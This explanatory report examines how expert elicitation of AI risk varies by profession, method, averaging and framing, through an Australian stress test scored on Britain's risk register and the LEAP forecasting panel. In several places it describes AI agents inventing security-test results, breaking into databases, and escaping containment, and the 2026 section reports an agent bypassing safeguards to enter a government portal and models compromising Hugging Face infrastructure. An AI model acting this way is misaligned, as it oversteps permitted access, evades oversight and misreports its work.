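# Do technical and policy experts estimate AI risk differently?

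## What are experts asked to estimate, and who counts as an expert?

Governments plan for floods and epidemics partly by using data on past ones. There is little data so far on serious harm from artificial intelligence, so officials and researchers use expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting experts' judgements, usually as numbers. They have questioned AI researchers this way for more than a decade, and more recently panels that also include economists, policy analysts and public officials. Governments can use the answers in national risk assessments, which compare the main threats to a country by likelihood and impact.

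Engineers who build AI systems and officials who draft rules for them know different things, and a government that consulted only one group might get a different picture of the danger than if it consulted the other. Few studies can show whether it would, because most pool everyone's answers into one figure. A fair comparison between professions also requires that everyone answered the same question and that the people in each group actually belong to the profession they are assigned to. Both conditions are harder to meet than they seem.

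### Likelihood, severity and adequacy

Studies of AI risk collect three kinds of judgement. Likelihood is the probability that a defined harm of at least a stated size happens within a stated period. Severity is how large the harm would be if it happened, in deaths, money or another stated measure. Adequacy is whether present laws and safeguards are enough for a given risk. One judgement does not determine the others. For example, a lawyer may think a particular attack improbable and still call the law inadequate because no agency would have the power to respond.

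An estimate of likelihood has no clear meaning unless the size of the harm, the period and the safeguards are specified. Suppose an expert is asked about a hypothetical attack in which criminals use AI to break into a country's hospital networks and lock the patient records. The expert puts the yearly chance at 40% for an attack that closes at least one hospital for a day, 5% for one that shuts down a whole network for a week and causes at least one death, and 0.1% for one that kills 1,000 people. If the years are independent, the chance over five years is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, where p is the yearly chance. Suppose also that better backups and staff training would halve each yearly figure.

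| Harm (invented figures) | One year | Five years | Five years, with better safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one hospital closes for a day | 40% | 92% | 67% |
| A network shuts for a week and at least one patient dies | 5% | 23% | 12% |
| At least 1,000 people die | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.25% |

All nine numbers come from one person whose beliefs stay the same. Two experts who share those beliefs could answer "92%" and "0.25%" if a minister asked them only about "the risk of an AI attack on hospitals".

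Real studies show the same sensitivity. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to 2030. The researchers chose five years because a shorter period might tie people too closely to current systems, while ten or fifteen would add uncertainty without making the answers more useful. For the category that covers weapons and cyberattacks, the panel gave a 21% chance of catastrophic harm if governments and organisations carried on as before, and 12% if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk. The researchers deliberately kept that second description brief and concede that experts may have pictured different policies.

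Their definition of "catastrophic" matters even more. It includes more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or a global collapse of democracy, so the 21% is not a forecast of a million deaths alone. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. Some of that gap may come from the people asked, since the tournaments included practised forecasters, but anyone should give a far lower probability to a death toll 800 times higher.

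Severity ratings can also depend on which harm an expert considers. Saeri and colleagues gave their panel a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), with examples for ten kinds of harm. Hospitals being unable to function and 1 to 99 deaths are both level 3, while a breach of more than a million people's private data and a loss of $200 million are both level 4. A doctor thinking of patients could therefore rate an attack on a large hospital network 3, while a privacy lawyer thinking of records could rate the same attack 4.

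Each expert then spread 100 points across the five levels, so one answer covers both likelihood and severity. The average of the levels, weighted by the points, is the "mean severity", which doesn't show how the points were spread. Suppose expert A gives 5, 15, 40, 30 and 10 points to levels 1 through 5, while expert B gives 75 points to level 3 and 25 to level 4. Both have a mean severity of 3.25, but A puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and B puts it at zero.

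Saeri and colleagues did not ask which safeguards work. The drop from 21% to 12% is the panel's guess about what extra effort would achieve, and it does not measure whether the panel thought present law was good enough. The Australian survey behind *Horizon 2*, Good Ancestors' submission to the Australian government, asked separately about current government measures, and the submission reports experts' views of those measures and of the threats under different headings.

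### Four professions with blurred borders

Four professional groups matter most for AI risk. Technical experts build or study AI systems in universities, institutes or companies. Policy experts work on public policy on AI in government, think tanks or universities. Security experts work in cybersecurity, defence, intelligence or emergency planning. Legal experts are practising or academic lawyers who judge which duties and powers apply to AI.

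Almost no study sorts people exactly into technical and policy experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defined an expert as anyone who had published in the previous year in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. That is close to sorting by training, and it leaves out nearly all officials, lawyers and emergency planners. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) sorted 339 experts by the main employer they reported on joining, into 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy experts. Saeri and colleagues recorded the type of organisation people worked for and let them declare their own expertise in any of the 24 risks.

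A researcher with a doctorate in machine learning who still publishes at a leading AI conference but now advises ministers at a think tank would count as an AI researcher for Grace and colleagues and as a policy expert for Murphy and colleagues. Saeri and colleagues would classify the same person as working at an "other research organization" and as an expert in whichever risks that person ticked.

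Such people are common enough to affect results. Of the 76 industry employees in Murphy and colleagues' panel, the researchers found 35 through computer science papers, referrals or other categories, then moved them to the industry group. The policy group includes both technical analysts and lawyers, with staff from Epoch AI, which measures trends in computing power and AI performance, and from the Institute for Law & AI. There is no separate group for lawyers or security experts. Self-described expertise also overlaps. Of the 272 members of Saeri and colleagues' panel, 163 claimed expertise in AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain, a largely technical problem, and 155 claimed it in governance failure, so at least 46 claimed both.

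Groups that mix people with different training tend to make professions look more alike than they are. Suppose that technically trained people put some risk at 5% on average and policy experts without technical training put it at 15%. If three in ten members of the "policy" group are technical by training, the group's average is 12%, and the measured gap is seven points instead of ten. A finding of no difference between professions may therefore reflect either real agreement or mixed groups.

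The people who reply to a survey can also differ from those invited. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of their respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good with limited resources, compared with 14% of the people on their target list. They defined such ties broadly, including anyone whose work centred on AI safety, for example. Employees of the leading AI labs made up 18% of the list but only 8% of respondents. The researchers corrected for both differences by giving some answers more weight, and the overall results barely changed. Saeri and colleagues made no such correction and warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their colleagues do. Their panel also allowed little comparison by employer, because only 12 of those who named one worked in government and 9 at a frontier AI company.

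### Survey, Delphi study and forecasting panel

The simplest method is a one-off survey, which collects each person's answers once and can reach many people. For their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 authors, and 2,778 replied. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, reports a 15% response rate in its *FAQ* and explains that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to take part.

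Respondents to a one-off survey cannot return to a question they misread, and wording can have a large effect. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities and gave a year for each, and their answers put a 50% chance 17 years away. The other half received fixed years and gave a probability for each, which put it 34 years away. Yet when AI Impacts varied the question on human extinction, adding a limit of 100 years to one version, the median was 5% or 10% each time. AI Impacts takes this as a sign that the result is robust. The result could also mean that respondents picked a small round number and paid little attention to the time limit.

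Besides framing, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists selection bias and anchoring, the influence of a number respondents have already seen, among the weaknesses of expert surveys. Selection bias can be large. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event answered an adapted version of the extinction question. Their median answer fell in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The slightly different wording and the more than two years between the surveys may explain some of the difference, but the audience had also chosen to attend an event on the subject.

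A Delphi study questions anonymous experts over several rounds, so that they can see one another's answers and reasons and revise their own. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and in the second and third they showed each expert charts of the panel's ratings along with other people's written comments. This process removes disagreement that comes only from a misunderstood definition, and anonymity makes it harder for a well-known expert to sway the others. But the final answers are not independent, since everyone has seen the panel's earlier ones. People also drop out, and 58 of the 272 experts in this study did not finish. When the answers do converge, researchers cannot fully separate persuasion from conformity, and if a harm is loosely defined, no later event can show who was right.

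A forecasting panel is designed for that last check. Murphy and colleagues' panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025, asks the same people five or six questions a month, with written rules for how each question will resolve. It includes experts and 60 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. Members earn prizes for accuracy under scoring rules that reward them, on average, for stating what they really believe. The best known of these rules is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 if they say 70% and 0.27 if they exaggerate to 95%.

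In 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven major problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts said more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. Under the scoring rule, a forecast of 81% would score about 0.04 if the question resolves as yes and 0.66 if it resolves as no, while a forecast of 30% would score 0.49 if yes and 0.09 if no. Questions with nearer dates can be checked sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that AI systems' benchmark results outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations.

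The Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare the accuracy of its expert groups as more questions resolve, which a one-off survey cannot do. Nobody can wait until 2100 to check a catastrophe forecast, so the researchers hope to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range views deserve weight. But skill at predicting test scores may not carry over to predicting deaths. Some questions also have no outside answer and resolve according to the panel's own answers in 2030.

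### Median against mean

Experts' answers can be summarized by the median, which is the middle answer when all are in order, or by the mean, which is their sum divided by their number. For AI risk the two can differ widely, because many people give small probabilities, nobody can go below zero, and a few go very high. Suppose nine people answer 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 40 and 80%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.3%. If the highest answer rises from 80% to 100%, the mean rises to 18.6% and the median stays at 5%.

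Those invented figures are close to real ones. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the 2023 question about extinction or permanent disempowerment, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. A newspaper or a minister could correctly report either that the typical researcher says 5% or that researchers say 16% on average.

Estimated dates also depend on whether the median or the mean is reported. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a reposting of a much older survey, asked by which year there would be an even chance of human-level machine intelligence, and allowed any year up to 5000. The median was 2040 and the mean 2081, because an answer could be thousands of years after the median but only a few years before it. The choice also affects the gap between groups, since people surveyed through a conference on artificial general intelligence and people surveyed through one on the philosophy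 and theory of AI were 8 years apart by the median and 19 by the mean.

The choice between mean and median matters more in small groups. If one of 12 government officials answers 90% instead of 10%, the mean rises by almost seven points, while the median may not change. Published studies also differ in which average they report. Murphy and colleagues mostly report medians, while Saeri and colleagues' 21% for weapons and cyberattacks is a mean. Comparing that 21% with the AI researchers' median of 5% would not isolate the effect of profession, because the two figures also cover different harms and time limits and use different averages.

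## What did experts say when a national risk method was applied to AI in Australia?

Surveys that ask about different harms over different periods are hard to compare. Governments have the same difficulty comparing floods, strikes and terrorist attacks, so Britain rates them all with one method. In August 2025 the Australian charity Good Ancestors asked 64 experts with backgrounds in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law to rate five threats from AI using the British method.

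### How Britain rates a threat

The British government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a shorter version, the *National Risk Register*. The 2025 edition covers 89 risks, including pandemics, cyberattacks, heatwaves and the insolvency of a major public supplier. Each risk has an "owner", the department or agency responsible for rating it.

The owner starts with a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of the threat once officials have ruled out highly unlikely variations. In the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the pandemic scenario has up to half the population falling ill. These scenarios give officials a common basis for comparing risks and are not predictions. Without that basis, according to official guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the assessment might compare the best case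 for some risks with the worst case for others.

Officials next estimate the likelihood of this scenario, over five years for accidents and natural hazards and over two for malicious threats, because attackers' plans change more quickly. They can estimate the chance of a flood from records and models, but for an attack they weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the weakness of the target. They then convert the likelihood from a percentage to a score from 1 to 5, and the scores correspond to a set of phrases that British intelligence analysts use.

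| Score | Chance within the period | Corresponding phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over 25% | "Unlikely" (25–35%), "realistic probability" (40–50%), "likely or probable" (55–75%), "highly likely" (80–90%) or "almost certain" (95–100%) |
| 4 | 5–25% | "Highly unlikely" |
| 3 | 1–5% | "Remote chance" |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | "Remote chance" |
| 1 | Under 0.2% | "Remote chance" |

A 15% chance is therefore labelled "highly unlikely" and scores 4 out of 5. The scale has this shape because all the events in the register are fairly unlikely. Five equal steps from 0 to 100% would give most of them the lowest score.

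The owner scores impact from 0 to 5 on each of seven kinds of harm: harm to people, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. Officials combine the seven scores into one. For deaths, the lowest level is 1 to 8 and the highest is more than 1,000.

Experts from industry, charities, universities and government then review the ratings, point out uncertainties and help to resolve inconsistencies. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), officials organised the review groups for the 2022 assessment by theme, such as cyber risks, and by type of impact, such as damage to essential services. The finished rating becomes a dot on a matrix, with likelihood along the bottom and impact up the side. A scenario one step further right is about five times more likely. Lines from the dot show how uncertain the rating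 is.

AI has no dot on the matrix, which is for sudden events that need an emergency response. The 2025 register mentions AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The UK government analyses these risks separately in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers 26 of them, including the use and capability of AI. The analysis relies on future scenarios because probability scores work less well for systemic, long-lasting problems.

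A member of parliament asked whether the next register would include a loss of control over AI. The minister Jarvis (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that a separate AI risk register, kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, already includes such scenarios. The next register, published in July 2026, has new entries for a "digital resilience failure" and for attacks on data infrastructure, and the owners of all risks must now show how chronic risks such as AI could make their own risk worse. AI itself is still not on the matrix. Good Ancestors therefore used the British method on threats for which Britain has published no scores.

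### Five threats and three questions

The charity Good Ancestors published its AI Legislation Stress Test on 19 August 2025. The Productivity Commission, the Australian government's economic advisory body, had called for a pause on mandatory rules for high-risk AI until officials had worked out which risks existing regulators could handle, and Good Ancestors offered its test as that analysis. It used the British method partly because, as it wrote in The Strategist's *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), Australia has no national risk assessment of its own. The closest Australian equivalent came seven months later, when ANU National Security College's *Australian Attitudes to National Security, Risk and Resilience* (2026) used the general public's views to place risks on a matrix of likelihood and consequence.

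Two of the charity's five threats concern AI agents, systems that carry out tasks online with little supervision. In "unreliable agent actions", an agent tries to do what its user wants but fails in a harmful way, for example by inventing the results of a security test it never ran. In "unauthorised agent actions", the agent competently pursues something its user did not intend. The charity's example is an agent that breaks into confidential databases while doing market research.

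Another two threats concern people who misuse AI. "Open-weight misuse" involves models that anyone can download, so users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the model. "Access to dangerous capabilities" means a model helps people without much skill to carry out cyberattacks or make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. In the remaining threat, "loss of control", an AI company loses control of a model that copies itself, improves itself or gets past its containment measures.

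For each threat, the experts judged whether current government measures were adequate. They also estimated how likely the threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, and how severe the harm could be if it happened. Harm counted as at least moderate if it reached about 9 deaths, 18 casualties or A$20 million in economic cost. The severity levels had the same death tolls as the British ones but mostly different names.

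| Deaths | Economic cost in the stress test | Name in the stress test | Name in the British register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Under A$20 million | Limited | Minor |
| 9–40 | A$20–200 million | Moderate | Limited |
| 41–200 | A$200 million–2 billion | Significant | Moderate |
| 201–1,000 | A$2–20 billion | Severe | Significant |
| Over 1,000 | Over A$20 billion | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |

Good Ancestors gave the main results in its later submission to the government on cybersecurity. All the figures below are shares of the panel.

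| Threat | Rated government measures inadequate | Put the chance of at least moderate harm at 55% or more | Rated severity "significant" or worse | Rated severity "catastrophic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 78% | 71% | 48% | Not given |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 80% | 47% | 43% | 9% |
| Open-weight misuse | 86% | 52% | 67% | 17% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 84% | 33% | 77% | 42% |
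| Loss of control | 93% | 18% | 74% | 54% |

These percentages are shares of experts, so the 71% for unreliable agents means that about seven in ten panel members thought moderate harm more likely than not. The panel's median probability estimate was 55–75% ("likely or probable") for unreliable agents and open-weight misuse, 40–50% for dangerous capabilities, and 10–20% for loss of control. The report's press release, Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), described four of the five threats as a "realistic probability" or "likely", so the median for unauthorised agents was probably 40–50% as well.

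The panel rated the more likely threats as less severe. The experts considered unreliable agents the most likely to cause harm, but fewer than half thought the harm could reach 41 deaths or A$200 million. They rated loss of control the least likely, with a median severity of "catastrophic". They gave top priority to dangerous capabilities, which had the second-smallest share of experts who thought moderate harm more likely than not. However, 77% rated the potential harm from dangerous capabilities "significant" or worse, the largest share for any threat. Views of government measures varied much less between threats, and at least 78% of experts called the measures inadequate for each one.

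### The likelihood of one harm and the severity of another

Experts estimated a 40–50% chance that dangerous capabilities would cause moderate harm or worse within five years. Their median severity estimate was "severe", meaning 201 to 1,000 deaths or A$2–20 billion. A single cyberattack that cost A$20 million and injured nobody would meet the threshold for the likelihood estimate. The article in The Strategist gave the two figures in consecutive sentences, so a reader could easily mistake the 40–50% for the chance of hundreds of deaths.

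The chance of severe or catastrophic harm is the chance of at least moderate harm multiplied by the share of those cases that are severe or catastrophic. Suppose that of every 100 such cases, 60 are moderate, 30 significant, 8 severe and 2 catastrophic. If the chance of at least moderate harm is 45%, the chance of severe or catastrophic harm is 45% × 10%, or 4.5%. On the British scale, 4.5% would score 3 and 45% would score 5.

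The chance of severe harm implied by the experts' answers depends on how they understood "potential severity". If an expert answered "severe" and meant the typical outcome, they must have thought at least half of the harmful cases would be that bad, which puts the chance of severe harm at 20% or more. An expert who meant the worst plausible outcome could give the same answer and believe the chance was 1%. The British method avoids this problem because officials give both ratings to a single written scenario.

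Combining two medians is also difficult because they may come from different people. In a panel of three, for example, one expert might give a 70% chance of moderate harm, another a 45% chance of severe harm, and the third a 5% chance of catastrophic harm. The medians are 45% and "severe". If the first and third experts swapped severity answers, the medians would stay the same, but the panel would be far more alarmed, because one expert would now give a 70% chance of catastrophe. Finding out which kind of panel Good Ancestors had would require each expert's paired answers.

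The summaries also leave it unclear whether severity means the toll of one event or a yearly toll. The submission's key to the severity levels gives no period, but its results for unreliable agents add the word "annually". The article and the press release also describe the deaths and costs from dangerous capabilities as annual. If even the lowest "severe" toll, 201 deaths, recurred every year for five years, the total would be 1,005 deaths, which is enough for "catastrophic" as a single total. The press release also describes the 42% who chose "catastrophic" for dangerous capabilities as expecting that result unless the government introduces effective regulation, whereas the submission simply describes severity if the threat occurs.

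The ratings for agents are less startling than they look, because financial losses alone can reach the threshold. Good Ancestors mentions a July 2025 case in which an AI coding agent deleted a company's critical database during a freeze on changes. A similar mistake at a bank or a large retailer could plausibly cost more than A$20 million. An expert who expected several failures that expensive, but no deaths, would have been right to answer "likely". The published figures don't show whether the experts had financial losses or deaths in mind.

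### Australian ratings on the British scale

The article compared the Australian results with British ratings. Its boldest comparison was that loss of control is similar to a pandemic in both likelihood and consequence. This is correct on the matrix. Loss of control scores 4 for likelihood, because the median estimate of 10–20% falls in the 5–25% band, and 5 for consequence, because the median severity is catastrophic. A pandemic has the same two scores in the British register.

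But the British 5–25% is the chance of the catastrophic pandemic, with up to half the population ill, while the Australian 10–20% is the chance of a loss of control that kills perhaps nine people or costs A$20 million. If only one such case in ten became catastrophic, the chance of catastrophe would be 1–2%, and the score would fall to 3. The top impact level also has no upper limit, so an event that kills 1,100 people gets the same impact score as a pandemic that kills several hundred thousand.

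The article also called 10–20% "far from a remote chance". That is literally true on the British scale, where "remote chance" stops at 5%, but the scale's phrase for 10–20% is "highly unlikely". An official who read only "highly unlikely" and a minister who saw only the score of 4 out of 5 might form opposite impressions of the same estimate.

The time period also affects the scores. Good Ancestors used five years for every threat, whereas Britain would use two for open-weight misuse and dangerous capabilities, which involve attackers. If the risk is constant over time, a 40–50% chance over five years is about 18–24% over two. That moves dangerous capabilities from a score of 5 to 4, and from "realistic probability" to "highly unlikely". If the danger grows as models improve, the figure for the first two years would be even lower.

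The change of score matters because the Australian medians, taken at face value, would have put dangerous capabilities in an empty part of Britain's 2025 risk matrix. No risk that year had both the top likelihood score and an impact above 200 deaths or the equivalent. The 2026 edition has one, terrorist attacks in publicly accessible places. The two-year figure would put dangerous capabilities alongside severe space weather and outbreaks of an emerging infectious disease, which is still a serious rating. Even that rating assumes the 40–50% refers to severe harm, which it doesn't.

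Good Ancestors also claimed that all five AI threats exceed traditional security risks such as terrorist attacks on public transport. Britain's 2025 register gives transport attacks an impact of 3, or 41–200 deaths, and a likelihood of 4. Only 43% of the Australian panel thought unauthorised agents could do that much damage, though the panel rated harm from them as more likely than Britain rates a transport attack. Ranking these agents above transport attacks therefore depends on giving likelihood more weight than impact, and on comparing a five-year chance with a two-year one.

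The two documents use different names for the same levels of harm, which can mislead readers who compare them. The stress test's "moderate" and "severe" levels correspond to Britain's "limited" and "significant". The money thresholds are similar. At roughly two Australian dollars to the pound, A$20 million is about £10 million, the start of the British "tens of millions". The death tolls are identical, but Australia has only about two-fifths of Britain's population, so each level represents a proportionally larger loss there.

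More fundamentally, the two countries' methods differ in who does the rating. British departments can use records, models and classified intelligence to produce their scores, which outside experts then challenge. The Australian scores came directly from experts' opinions. A 4 from the survey therefore rests on different evidence than a 4 from a department, even if both fall in the same square of the risk matrix.

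### What a pooled panel can show about professions

The stress test is one of the few studies in which a single panel of technical, policy, security and legal experts answered the same questions. It could have shown whether lawyers rate the law more harshly than engineers do, or whether security specialists expect more misuse. However, Good Ancestors' public summaries pool the results across professions and don't give the number of experts in each field. Even a full breakdown would be unreliable, because the five fields would average only about 13 experts each.

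The pooled figures still put some limits on how much the professions can have differed. For loss of control, more than 93% of the panel called government measures inadequate, so at most four people can have disagreed. Even if all four were lawyers, a majority of lawyers would still have chosen "inadequate" as long as the panel included at least nine. The professions must therefore have broadly agreed on this threat, unless one of them had only a handful of members. For unreliable agents, 22% of the panel, or about 14 people, did not choose "inadequate". Those 14 could include every member of one profession, so the figures don't rule out a split between professions on this threat.

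The published likelihood results don't show whether experts from different fields disagreed. For unauthorised agents, 47% of the panel put the chance of moderate harm at 55% or more, and the rest put it lower or gave no estimate. That 47% could have been spread evenly across the fields, or it could have included nearly every AI researcher on the panel and hardly any lawyers.

Good Ancestors, an advocacy charity, also chose the panel and the threats. It campaigns for an Australian AI Act and an AI safety institute, and its cybersecurity submission used the results to recommend both. It also helps organise Australians for AI Safety, the campaign that issued the press release. The release described the panel as people from top universities, law firms and AI labs. The contributors it named included Justin Olive, head of AI safety at Arcadia Impact, and Alexander Saeri, an AI governance researcher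 and first author of the 2026 study of 272 experts. People who already work on AI safety may well be more worried than other lawyers or engineers.

The choice of threats probably had at least as much effect on the adequacy results. Good Ancestors acknowledged that existing regulators have most AI risks under control. The medicines regulator deals with AI in medical devices, for example, and the aviation regulator with AI in aircraft. The charity chose five threats that cut across those responsibilities and asked whether the government's measures were adequate, so a high share of "inadequate" answers is to be expected. The 78–93% figures don't show what the panel thought of Australian AI law as a whole, since nobody asked it about medical devices, privacy or discrimination.

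There is some evidence against the idea that the panel simply endorsed the campaign. An alarmist panel could have rated everything as likely, yet only 18% did so for loss of control, the threat that most concerns many people in AI safety. For unauthorised agents, 11% of the experts thought existing measures adequate and another 9% moderately adequate. The ordering of the threats therefore seems more informative than the absolute levels. (How governments should choose their experts is a question for a later section.)

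### Policy and incidents since 2025

The stress test appeared while the government was moving away from new legislation. Ministers had proposed mandatory guardrails in September 2024, but by 2025 they favoured a lighter approach with more emphasis on productivity, according to *Australian AI regulation* by the law firm Lander & Rogers. The National AI Plan, published on 2 December 2025, left out the mandatory rules. In its safety section, the government argued that existing laws could apply to AI. ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, criticised this position in *Australia's official plan for AI safety* as little more than a single bullet point. Most of the 64 experts in the stress test had rejected the same position for the five threats they assessed.

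The government did adopt one of the charity's recommendations shortly before the plan came out, when it announced an AI Safety Institute, to open in early 2026. Lundie (2025), in *Australia To Establish AI Safety Institute*, expected it to concentrate on technical testing and information sharing, like its British counterpart. According to ADM+S, the assistant minister Andrew Charlton later said the institute would test new models, help regulators respond to new risks and shape the safe development of AI. Good Ancestors polled 139 professionals about the institute. According to Cyber Daily's *Experts excited by Australian AI Safety Institute opportunities* (2026), they were enthusiastic but warned that too much bureaucracy could put off the best candidates.

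In 2026, AI agents began to do what the stress test had described. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent entered the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal without permission. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the prototype model had bypassed its safeguards during training and reached a section that held private files. OpenAI told the government in September by emailing a general address that staff checked once a day. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* describes another incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

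The June incident closely resembles the charity's example of an unauthorised agent, which broke into databases to finish its research. The July incident fits part of the charity's definition of loss of control, because the models got past the measures meant to contain them. Neither confirms the panel's likelihood estimates, which covered harm in Australia of at least 9 deaths or A$20 million. The information the agent reached was not sensitive personal data, according to Mayger (2026), in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct consequences minor. The panel's five-year period also runs until 2030. The incidents do show that agents take such actions outside laboratories, which an expert could still reasonably have doubted in August 2025.

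These events are better evidence on whether existing measures are adequate. The Australian government did not learn of the breach of its own website for almost three months. Even in November, Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* reported that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. Good Ancestors, a charity, had warned of this gap in 2025. Criminal offences usually require both a forbidden act and a guilty mind, and the charity said an agent might commit the act while its user intended nothing unlawful. A government review of the incident made 18 recommendations. It proposed that ministers consider changing the criminal law, including by creating a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

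On 10 November 2026 the government accepted all 18 and announced a regulator for AI safety. Albanese had already promised legislation on national AI standards in July, which Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot* expected to reach parliament in early 2027. The November announcement added that companies building the most advanced models would have to keep security controls in place, identify and manage serious risks, let the AI Safety Institute test their models and report incidents quickly, or face penalties.

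Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the review had found Australia's cybersecurity protections to be very good, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The article also quoted the head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asking where the government would find people capable of testing the models. Much of the law is still undecided. The government has not yet published draft legislation, set a starting date or said which companies and models the rules will cover, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

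## Do computer scientists, industry staff and policy researchers forecast AI differently?

The Australian stress test averaged about 13 experts per field, too few to show whether lawyers and engineers disagree. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, has larger groups, with 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

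In the first three surveys, the four professions gave very similar forecasts of how fast AI would improve and spread. It is much less clear whether they agree about harm, because the institute's summary of its main survey on harm gives only a combined figure for all experts.

### Surveys before LEAP

In 2014 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom published the survey later reposted as *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. According to Murphy and colleagues, it showed that experts on the theory of AI were more likely than others to reply and to worry about AI's negative effects. If worried people are more likely to answer a survey about the future of AI, the theorists may have looked more worried for that reason alone. Theorists are also a poor stand-in for policy experts, since many of those in the survey came from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI.

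Most later surveys recruited people who had published at AI conferences, so they could not compare professions. In the largest, a survey of AI authors by Grace and colleagues, the wide gap between the median and mean estimates for extinction shows how much members of one profession can disagree. In an earlier survey by Grace and other colleagues, published in 2018, the people who replied had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than those who did not, and such people were more optimistic about how soon human-level AI would arrive. Forecasts may therefore depend on seniority as well as employer, and a comparison of professions can confuse the two if one group is younger.

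### Who represents each profession on LEAP

The institute looked for prominent people whom policymakers would likely consult. It chose computer scientists mainly by citations and highly rated conference papers, and economists by their work on technology or their general standing. It found industry staff through their contributions to leading models or their jobs at well-funded AI companies, and policy researchers through think tank staff lists.

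The groups are narrower than their names suggest. Of the 76 computer scientists, 41 are professors. Only 20 of the 76 industry employees work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the group's forecasts do not represent those companies. The policy group consists of researchers at organisations such as Brookings and RAND, two large American think tanks, so its forecasts are weak evidence of what officials who write or enforce rules expect.

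About 11% of the policy researchers on the institute's recruitment lists took part, compared with 8.5% of the computer scientists and economists and 3.5% of the industry staff. The institute weighted the answers, but weighting cannot correct for differences it did not record between the industry staff who took part and those who did not, such as how busy they were building models.

The experts who joined took the work seriously, with the median expert spending 44 minutes on each survey. The institute paid them about $167 per survey.

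### The 32 significant differences

The first three waves covered general AI progress, AI in science, and the adoption and social effects of AI. Murphy and colleagues selected the 68 forecasts in which either a higher or a lower number clearly meant more AI progress. One example is the share of American ride-hailing trips that driverless cars will provide in 2030. The four professions form six pairs, which gives 68 × 6 = 408 comparisons.

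The researchers made each comparison with a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks the answers from two groups together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. They counted a difference as statistically significant if a gap that large would appear less than 5% of the time between two groups with the same views. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) met that standard. Murphy and colleagues concluded that this was similar to what chance would produce, and that it casts doubt on the popular belief that economists are sceptical about AI and company staff are optimistic.

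A test with a 5% threshold gives a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no real difference, so chance alone should produce about 20 significant results in 408 tests, somewhat fewer than the 32 found. If the tests were independent, like separate coin tosses, 32 or more false alarms would occur only about one time in 100. That would suggest the professions did differ on something.

But the tests are far from independent, because the 68 forecasts come from no more than 18 questions. For drug discovery, for example, each expert gave low, middle and high estimates for 2027, 2030 and 2040, and an expert who is optimistic in one of these nine forecasts will usually be optimistic in the others. The six pairs of professions also overlap, since each profession appears in three of them. If policy researchers happened to be unusually optimistic about AI-discovered drugs, that alone could produce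 27 significant results (nine forecasts times three pairs).

The 32 significant results could therefore come from one or two real disagreements, or from one or two samples that were unrepresentative by chance. If the 408 tests contain about as much information as 100 independent ones, chance would produce five significant results per 100 on average, and eight or more about one time in eight. Eight in 100 is about the same rate as 32 in 408, so the observed number would not be unusual.

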